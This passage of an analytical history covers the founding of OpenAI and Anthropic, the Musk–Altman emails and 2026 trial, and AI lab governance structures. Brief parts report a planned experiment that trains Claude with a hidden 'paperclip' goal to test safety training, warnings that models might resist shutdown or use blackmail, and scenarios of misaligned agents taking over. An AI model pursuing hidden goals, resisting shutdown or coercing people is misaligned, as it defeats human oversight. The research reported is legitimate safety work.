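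The emails contradict part of this story, because they show that Musk can't have got the idea for OpenAI at SpaceX in August. On 24 June Altman sent him an outline for a laboratory of seven to ten people in Mountain View, California. Its mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman proposed a governing board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". What he heard at SpaceX may still have helped him to plan or recruit. The meeting may have mattered more to Hoffman, who was not in the June outline but was among OpenAI's first donors.

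Hassabis still had good reason to feel betrayed. Musk went to a meeting meant to oversee DeepMind after agreeing to start a competitor, and apparently didn't tell Hassabis. Hassabis's plan for a single AGI project could not work once people who shared his fears founded a rival.

Later events suggest that a second laboratory did speed up the race. The companies had been fairly cautious about releasing models until 2022, when, according to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". He has also said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, according to Axios, though he has an obvious interest in thinking that his competitors made things worse.

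A race might have happened without OpenAI. Facebook had offered more than Google for DeepMind, and in 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but the reviewer is unconvinced, because Altman and Musk seem to have started their race for reasons unrelated to China. Even if competition was bound to come, OpenAI may have brought it forward by several years.

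The same reasoning could also justify more laboratories. Each founder could plausibly argue that one more careful competitor would help, but every new laboratory made the race more crowded. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby described the early talks between Musk and Altman as "a competitive safety thing", with each new group promising to be safer than the last. Anthropic's founders later thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough, and Musk, who had long warned about extinction, started xAI in 2023.

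### What OpenAI told the public in 2015

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 in a statement that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted in full. Brockman and Sutskever, its main authors, wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to fathom how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". The funders had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

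The emails give a more competitive picture of the same project.

| Subject | Emails, May to November 2015 | Announcement, 11 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build the first general AI | Advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity |
| Google | The reason for starting | No mention |
| Sharing | The board decides what to do with the technology in unclear cases | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish, and patents shared with the world |
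| Dangerous discoveries | No release without the board's consent, under the bylaws | Distribute AI as widely "as is possible safely" |

The announcement left out the founders' desire to beat Google and their plan to give the board a veto over releases, though it doesn't contradict the emails. Three days earlier, both Musk and Altman had drafted openings that warned against concentrating the power of AI, but the final version dropped the warning. Brockman wanted the group to look neutral, partly to attract researchers.

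The founders were open about their fear of superintelligence. Altman had written about it in public posts in February, and Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons. They also hinted at the race in OpenAI's announcement, since becoming a "leading research institution" meant keeping up with Google.

### The argument about openness

In an interview at the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's systems could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected them to, but that they would be open source, so anyone could copy and use the code. Levy then asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used it. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AI systems working together would probably stop the occasional bad one. He was more worried about a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else".

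Scott Alexander replied a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test his. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because testing takes time. Dr. Good can win only with better researchers and a large lead, and he loses that lead if he publishes his work. Alexander concluded that publishing AI research openly would let the most careless person in the world decide how fast to go.

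Alexander accepted that openness made most sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, because many groups would then have systems of similar ability and no single owner could dominate the rest. But he thought governments could deal with an AI monopoly in that case, as they had with other powerful companies. If there was a hard takeoff, he saw no point in making sure that everyone had an AI, because there would be so little time between the first useful system and one that nobody could control that Altman's many good AIs would have no chance to restrain the bad one.

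The objection is strong if takeoff lasts weeks, but weaker if it lasts several years, because a company could then gain a great deal of power before a government worked out how to respond. Alexander took that danger lightly, and wrote that he would more or less accept Google taking over the world if the alternative was extinction. But a permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe. Publishing code is a poor way to prevent one, because a company with a hundred times as many chips can usually get much more out of the same program than everyone else.

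On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Alexander's post to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within an hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

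Within a month of the launch, where Altman had promised to share everything, Sutskever had therefore planned to stop sharing the science. The founders didn't keep the idea entirely private. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine that didn't mention recruitment but said that giving research away was best in the short term and might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous.

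The plan depends on researchers noticing that they are getting close to AGI, and they would have the least warning in a hard takeoff. Altman had written eleven months earlier that progress might look slow until it suddenly went vertical. By the time a laboratory sees clear signs, it may already have published most of what a careless competitor needs.

### The dispute over control in 2017

OpenAI's founders had expected talent to matter more than computing power. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that large computing clusters helped but were less important than the ideas of top researchers. By June 2017, he was telling Musk that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to be competitive. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces these messages to show why OpenAI had needed to raise billions of dollars.

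That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Musk also worried that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's discoveries. Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event".

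They then had to decide who would control the company. Musk wanted to own 50% to 60% of the shares, be chief executive and choose four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three other board seats. Musk acknowledged that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, so his four seats would give him only 25% of the votes.

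Musk may have intended to give up control, but his proposed rules did not guarantee that he would. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept his majority in place indefinitely.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". It said that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and so thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual, so resigning would not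 stop him.

OpenAI had about 55 employees at the time and nothing close to AGI. The argument only makes sense if the people making it thought they might really build a machine that gave its owner power over the world. They admitted that they had not been "seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed arrogant, and that the prospect of making money in two or three years had influenced them. They also asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motive and why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

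Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and that he refused to be a fool who funded their start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and OpenAI kept it for the moment.

OpenAI has since claimed that Musk justified his majority stake by saying he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. It also says he suggested during talks about succession that his children should control AGI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk proposed his children should inherit control of human-like AI* (2026). OpenAI made these claims while Musk was suing it, and they are weaker evidence than the emails from 2017.

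### Musk's departure

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted it to join Tesla, his car company, which could pay for the computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, gave him another argument against openness. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, Google could copy its discoveries and apply them on a much larger scale, so OpenAI might be making things worse. Unlike Alexander's objection, this one applies whether takeoff is fast or slow. Musk forwarded Karpathy's argument to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right". He thought that even with Tesla's money, the chance of providing a counterweight to Google was small.

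Brockman's reply shows how OpenAI's leaders tried to combine caution with competition. He wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that they were unwilling to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". But he also called for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He could reconcile the two partly because he believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. This was far too optimistic, as methods for aligning AI remain imperfect almost nine years later.

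OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. That April, OpenAI published its Charter. In December, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that they needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". He wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". The name is redacted in OpenAI's published copy but appears in The Tech Emails Files. In 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company to raise the money it needed.

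### The trial of 2026

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and Brockman revealed in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

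OpenAI and the court had released most of the important emails from 2015 to 2018 before the trial, so the trial mainly added testimony under oath. Altman told the jury that OpenAI began partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". His 2015 outline partly supports him, since it gave control to five people, but Altman had chosen all five and was one of them. By 2026 everyone involved also had a strong reason to remember the founding in their own favor. Musk, who owned a competitor, was seeking Altman's removal and $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm.

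Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* concluded that power struggles had quickly consumed a group founded to stop one company from monopolising AI. The emails support this, but the struggles don't prove the founders' fears were insincere. People who really believed that AGI would give its owner enormous power would have had more reason than most to fight over who controlled it.

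On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm had come earlier. Musk said he had not understood how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. But Altman had sent him a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019, and Musk had asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

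The jurors heard evidence about whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. But the court never ruled on whether it had broken them, and Musk called the result a "calendar technicality".

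## How former OpenAI staff came to found Anthropic

After Musk left, OpenAI raised the money to train much larger models, and in May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, its most powerful language model yet. By June 2021 at least eleven of its employees, including several who had led the work on GPT-3, had left for a new company called Anthropic. They still expected, as OpenAI did, that AI would transform the world, so they had to explain why another laboratory was needed.

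### What the founders said in 2020 and what they said later

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. According to OpenAI (2020), he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Neither Altman nor Amodei mentioned a disagreement. Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years to come, and Amodei had told staff earlier that month that everyone shared "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity".

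The rest of OpenAI's announcement suggests a possible reason for the departures. OpenAI had recently launched its first commercial product, a service that let customers use GPT-3, and was reorganising to bring research, products and safety closer together. Mira Murati, who took charge of research and products, said that using the models in products would give OpenAI experience of deploying them safely. The people who left wanted to spend less time on products, at least at first.

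Amodei's sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, left with him. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine others and called the split a "schism". Paul Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff, also left OpenAI in January 2021, but set up a research nonprofit instead of joining Anthropic.

Once Anthropic was established, its founders spoke more openly about why they had left OpenAI. By July 2023, they were saying that they had left to build a company that put safety first from the beginning (Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*). OpenAI declined to comment to Vox. In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the founders had not left because they opposed OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or the sale of AI products. He said the disagreement was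 about how to do these things, and that it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's. A year later, he described AI as an experiment and said Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

These accounts are compatible with the polite statements of 2020. But by the time the founders gave them, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and had made safety a large part of its reputation. There is much less public evidence about what the founders argued over in 2020 than about OpenAI's founding, which is documented in emails.

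### The argument of "Core views on AI safety"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the fullest statement of the founders' reasoning. It begins with the speed of progress. In 2019 several future founders had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how predictably a model improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. At the time they thought some abilities, such as logical reasoning, might be barriers to further progress, but models had since overcome several of these barriers.

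Anthropic based its forecast of human-level AI on the growth in computing power used to train models. OpenAI had used about 250 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Many of its staff felt that a jump that large could bring human-level performance on most tasks, though Anthropic admitted that this last step was intuition. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

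Anthropic then argued that nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably safe. People might have trouble checking the work of a machine more competent than they are, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also start a race in which companies or countries used systems they had no good reason to trust.

Anthropic thought the problem could be anywhere from very easy to impossible to solve, and planned for each case.

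| Difficulty of making advanced AI safe | What would follow | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with the disruption |
| Hard but possible | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough research can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
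| Impossible | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence and "sound the alarm" so that others stop too |

Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness in its plan for the worst case, in which making AI safe is impossible. That case could look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Anthropic therefore said it should assume it might be in the worst case unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

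The last part of the argument was that useful safety research needs the most capable models. Some dangers, such as skilled deception, might appear only as models approach human-level ability. Some safety methods also work only with large models. Constitutional AI, for example, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Anthropic added that researchers need to train models themselves and study their internals, so paying to use another company's model is not enough.

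In 2023, Vox described one such project, planned by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. He intended to train a version of Claude that would appear to answer questions normally while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the hidden goal. An outsider could not have run this experiment on Claude without control of its training.

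But much of Anthropic's early research did not need a frontier model. Its researchers had studied small language models and made progress in working out how neural networks compute their answers. They also planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous. The case for needing frontier models therefore rested more on predictions about later research than on what Anthropic was doing in 2023.

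### Did the danger justify another laboratory?

The founders already had access to some of the world's best models at OpenAI. Their argument for studying large models is therefore a reason to start a company only if OpenAI would not have let them do the research properly or would not have acted on the results. *Core views* does not explain why they thought either was true.

Anthropic acknowledged the main danger of its plan, that research meant to make AI safer could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. The founders' careers gave some reason to worry. They wrote that they had worked on scaling partly because models that could read and write would make it easier to experiment with human values. That work led to GPT-3, which became the basis of OpenAI's first product.

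The calculation for OpenAI's founding needs one more term here. A new laboratory lowers the total risk if:

**w × (g − n) + s > h**

As before, w is the new laboratory's chance of building AGI first, g is the risk of catastrophe if an existing laboratory builds it first, n is the risk if the new one does, and h is the extra risk from haste. The new term, s, is how much the laboratory lowers the risk even when it loses, because its rivals adopt its safety methods. If the risk is 20% when a rival wins and 10% when Anthropic does, a one-in-three chance of Anthropic winning lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points. If its presence also adds five points through haste, its influence on rivals has to lower the risk by at least another 1.7 points to offset the increase.

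Anthropic's case therefore relies heavily on other companies copying it. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objected that the company had not explained why they would do so. He also thought it had ignored the incentives of its founders, investors and employees, who would all gain enormously from going faster, and he wanted to know what would stop them.

Anthropic at first tried to limit its effect on the race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally did not publish research on making models more capable. Even so, a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot helped prompt OpenAI's rushed launch of ChatGPT that year.

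Anthropic ended this restraint and began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By November 2026, its newest model held the record on Epoch AI's combined index. Some critics say Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would stay behind the frontier.

Amodei replies that a successful, careful company creates a "race to the top". There is some evidence for this. When he promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). But letting evaluators in hurts a company much less than falling behind its rivals does, so the example is little evidence of whether competitors would copy a more burdensome precaution.

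Amodei also argued that if careful developers did not build AI, they might leave it to authoritarian governments. This argument supports some democratic country staying ahead more than it supports a third American company joining the two already building AI.

Jacob Coxon trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned on 8 September 2026. According to The State of AI, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and the head of Anthropic's alignment science team agreed the next day. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Someone can accept that figure and still work at Anthropic if they think the risk would be higher without the company.

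Christiano's career suggests that researchers could instead study frontier models without building a competing one. METR, which grew out of the nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI, has done this, and in 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data. But its researchers could do this work only because companies gave them access, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence they thought most useful. An independent group has less effect on the race, but it has much less control over what it can study and what happens next.

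### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind because of his concern about AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that the round had raised $124 million for research that needed a lot of computing power. Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term" and would eventually deploy its systems.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Altman had proposed him for OpenAI's board in 2015, and he was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had made AI risk one of its priorities. Another investor was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which worked on the long-term dangers of new technology. The other named investors were James McClave and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Their reasons for investing are less clear.

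In April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff, it raised $580 million in its second funding round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regarded AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future. Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024.

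| Round | Date | Amount | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried |

Thiel had backed DeepMind partly because few people believed in AGI. Several of Anthropic's first backers believed in it and feared it, which made it easier to raise money for a company with no product. But Anthropic soon needed so much money that it had to get most of it from people who expected a profit. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the first two rounds made up only about 0.5% of that.

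### How Anthropic explained its position to Claude

Anthropic restated the bet in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, a document written mainly for its model, Claude. It describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Amanda Askell wrote most of it. Joseph Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in 2021, wrote large parts, and Holden Karnofsky also contributed. Karnofsky had debated the danger with Tallinn in 2011, in the exchange that included Amodei's early remarks, and all three men later had a part in Anthropic.

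Anthropic's constitution calls its strategy a "calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have laboratories focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This is close to Altman's reasoning in May 2015. Neither argument accounts for the fact that, even if powerful AI is inevitable, an extra laboratory can affect how soon it arrives and how much time people have to prepare.

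Anthropic also explained that it needs to sell Claude because revenue pays for research on frontier models, and commercial success gives the company more influence over policy and the rest of the industry. By that reasoning, almost anything that helps Anthropic grow can count as helping its mission, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell the mission from ordinary business.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It acknowledges that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. It apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm Anthropic might be causing it, in case Claude can suffer. It also lists among the worst outcomes a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic's own employees or the company itself.

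### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic made its stock-market filing public on 26 October 2026. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders wrote in a letter to investors that they had started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

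The company said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to keep running (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It gave investors no assurance that its efforts to reduce such risks would work, or that it would achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Even if its own precautions worked, other companies might not adopt similar ones (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

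Anthropic's business plan is better evidence of what its founders believe than the length of the risk section in its prospectus, which proves little for any company. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centres on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. But it also warned them that models built by earlier models could inherit flaws that were "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for its staff to test properly.

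Six weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The company had said something similar in June: a slowdown might help if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)).

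This is consistent with the founding argument, since a careful company that falls behind loses its influence. But every other laboratory can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, none of them will slow down first. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while accepting that the AI's abilities might outpace safety. Shareholders have little financial reason to prevent human extinction in particular, because they can't lose more money from it than they would if Anthropic went bankrupt.

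Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic was more candid in its constitution, where it admitted that a wiser world would be developing AI differently.

### "Powerful AI" and the speed of takeoff

When he left OpenAI in 2020, Amodei spoke of "artificial general intelligence". In *Core views*, Anthropic usually wrote about "advanced AI". Since *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, Amodei has preferred "powerful AI", because he finds "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with hype and science fiction.

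The term "powerful AI" also sets a higher standard than "AGI". In its filing, Anthropic defined powerful AI as systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and can run for weeks with little human help, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI only to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Powerful AI is therefore closer to superintelligence, although a system only slightly better than the best experts would qualify. Someone who uses this term has less reason to ask how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence, because powerful AI is already most of the way there.

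Amodei expects AI to improve along a smooth exponential, with no single moment when AGI arrives. In a January 2026 interview summarised in Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he said AI's cognitive ability doubles every 4 to 12 months, depending on the measure. At those rates, it would increase between 8-fold and 512-fold over three years.

That month he also published *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. By September he thought that recursive self-improvement was beginning and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. That speed-up doesn't fit the smooth exponential he had described in January.

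OpenAI's leaders have used the word "takeoff" more freely. In a February 2023 post on planning for AGI, Altman wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that he expected people to adapt to each change as it came.

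Google DeepMind's researchers were more technical in their 145-page safety paper of 2025. They assumed that AI would not make large sudden jumps in ability without a matching increase in compute and research effort. But they thought that AI might take over research and speed up its own progress. People might then see years of progress in a few months, even though each step could be small relative to the effort behind it.

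## The company structures designed for AGI

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. The founders of all three laboratories thought this arrangement unsuitable for AGI. AGI could harm billions of people who owned no shares. It could also make more money than all existing companies combined, most of which would go to a small number of investors.

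Shareholders might take too much risk because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a new model that would probably raise its value by 5%. There is a 1% chance that the model will instead bankrupt the company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else, roughly a year of world output. The shareholders would gain about $40 billion on average by releasing it, while everyone else would lose an average of $1 trillion. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the larger a company's externalities, the less the public can rely on the usual rules of corporate control, and that AI might create the largest externalities ever.

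All three laboratories tried to give some power to people who would not profit from using it badly. But someone then has to make sure those people use it well. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls these people "agents without principals" because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody else.

### DeepMind's sale conditions and Project Mario

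When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up a safety and ethics board. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would give an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The founders were trying to keep AGI out of Google's control even though they had sold it the company.

These conditions turned out to be weak. The safety board met at SpaceX in 2015, when some of its guests were about to start a competitor, and it seems never to have met again. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-signed. Because Google owned and funded DeepMind, the founders could do little to enforce a promise except sue or resign.

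They had meanwhile tried to get something stronger, in a plan they called Project Mario. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, DeepMind would have had a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, each would have needed the votes of two independents for a majority, so whoever chose the independents could have had a great deal of influence over the result.

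DeepMind's leaders also planned to seek $5 billion from outside investors, which would have made them less dependent on Google. Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first donors, promised $1 billion.

Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. AI had become central to Google's products, and the company didn't want to lose control of research it was paying for. The founders' belief that AGI would be the most valuable invention in history weakened their position, because if they were right, Google had a strong reason to keep the people who might build it.

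The $5 billion of outside money might not have kept DeepMind independent for long either. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at that rate $5 billion would last less than four months. DeepMind would soon have needed another large backer, who would probably have asked for some control.

Hassabis came to think that having a say in Google's decisions mattered more than a formal structure. This looked sensible for several years, since Google put him in charge of its combined AI laboratories in 2023. But in August 2026 he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive and became chairman, as well as Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)).

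Staff in London wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real influence, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). It is too early to tell, because his new role may give him more say over Alphabet as a whole. But he does not have the legal right that Project Mario was meant to secure, to a say in what Google does with AGI.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

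OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 was a statement of principles that no outsider could enforce. In it, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI, it would stop competing and assist that rival instead. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise was meant to reduce haste. A laboratory can spend more time on safety tests if it knows its closest competitor will join it instead of overtaking it.

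To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to admit that it was behind, trust the other laboratory's motives and believe that AGI was near, and it alone would judge all three. The promise would be easiest to keep if one laboratory were far ahead, but a laboratory with a long lead has less need to hurry. In a close race, each laboratory could honestly think that the other should stop.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It has never publicly invoked this promise, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have the best claim to OpenAI's help. He wrote most of the Charter while working at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. By 2026, Anthropic's models were about as capable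 as OpenAI's. OpenAI could argue that Anthropic was not careful enough, or that AGI was further away than Amodei believed.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, but its founders did not want investors to own the proceeds of AGI. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a new for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors and employees could receive at most a fixed multiple of their investment, set at 100 times for the first investors, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the limit.

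If investors put in $100 million under this cap and are first in line for any profits, they can receive at most $10 billion.

| Total paid out | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion | 90% |
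| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $990 billion | 99% |

The cap therefore matters only if the returns are vast. If OpenAI had become an ordinary successful software company, its first investors would have earned as much as they would have from any similar start-up. The founders were planning for a future in which AGI produced a large part of the world's wealth, and nearly all of OpenAI's share would belong to a charity. Investors who thought this future unlikely could readily accept the cap, because they didn't expect to make the money they were giving up.

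The nonprofit's prospects worsened as OpenAI raised more money. OpenAI had said that later investors would get lower multiples, but those investors also put in much larger sums. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion. Even with a hypothetical cap of only 10 times its investment, it could have received $130 billion before the cap took effect.

OpenAI also advised its investors, in a warning that Fried and Reiter reproduce, to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It added that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

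The remark about money raises a problem for the cap, because if AGI made money unimportant, $990 billion would be of little use to the nonprofit, and control of the machines would matter much more. OpenAI had a separate rule about control. Its licence to Microsoft, its largest investor, covered only pre-AGI technology, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board could in principle have ended Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that it had.

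### The board crisis of November 2023

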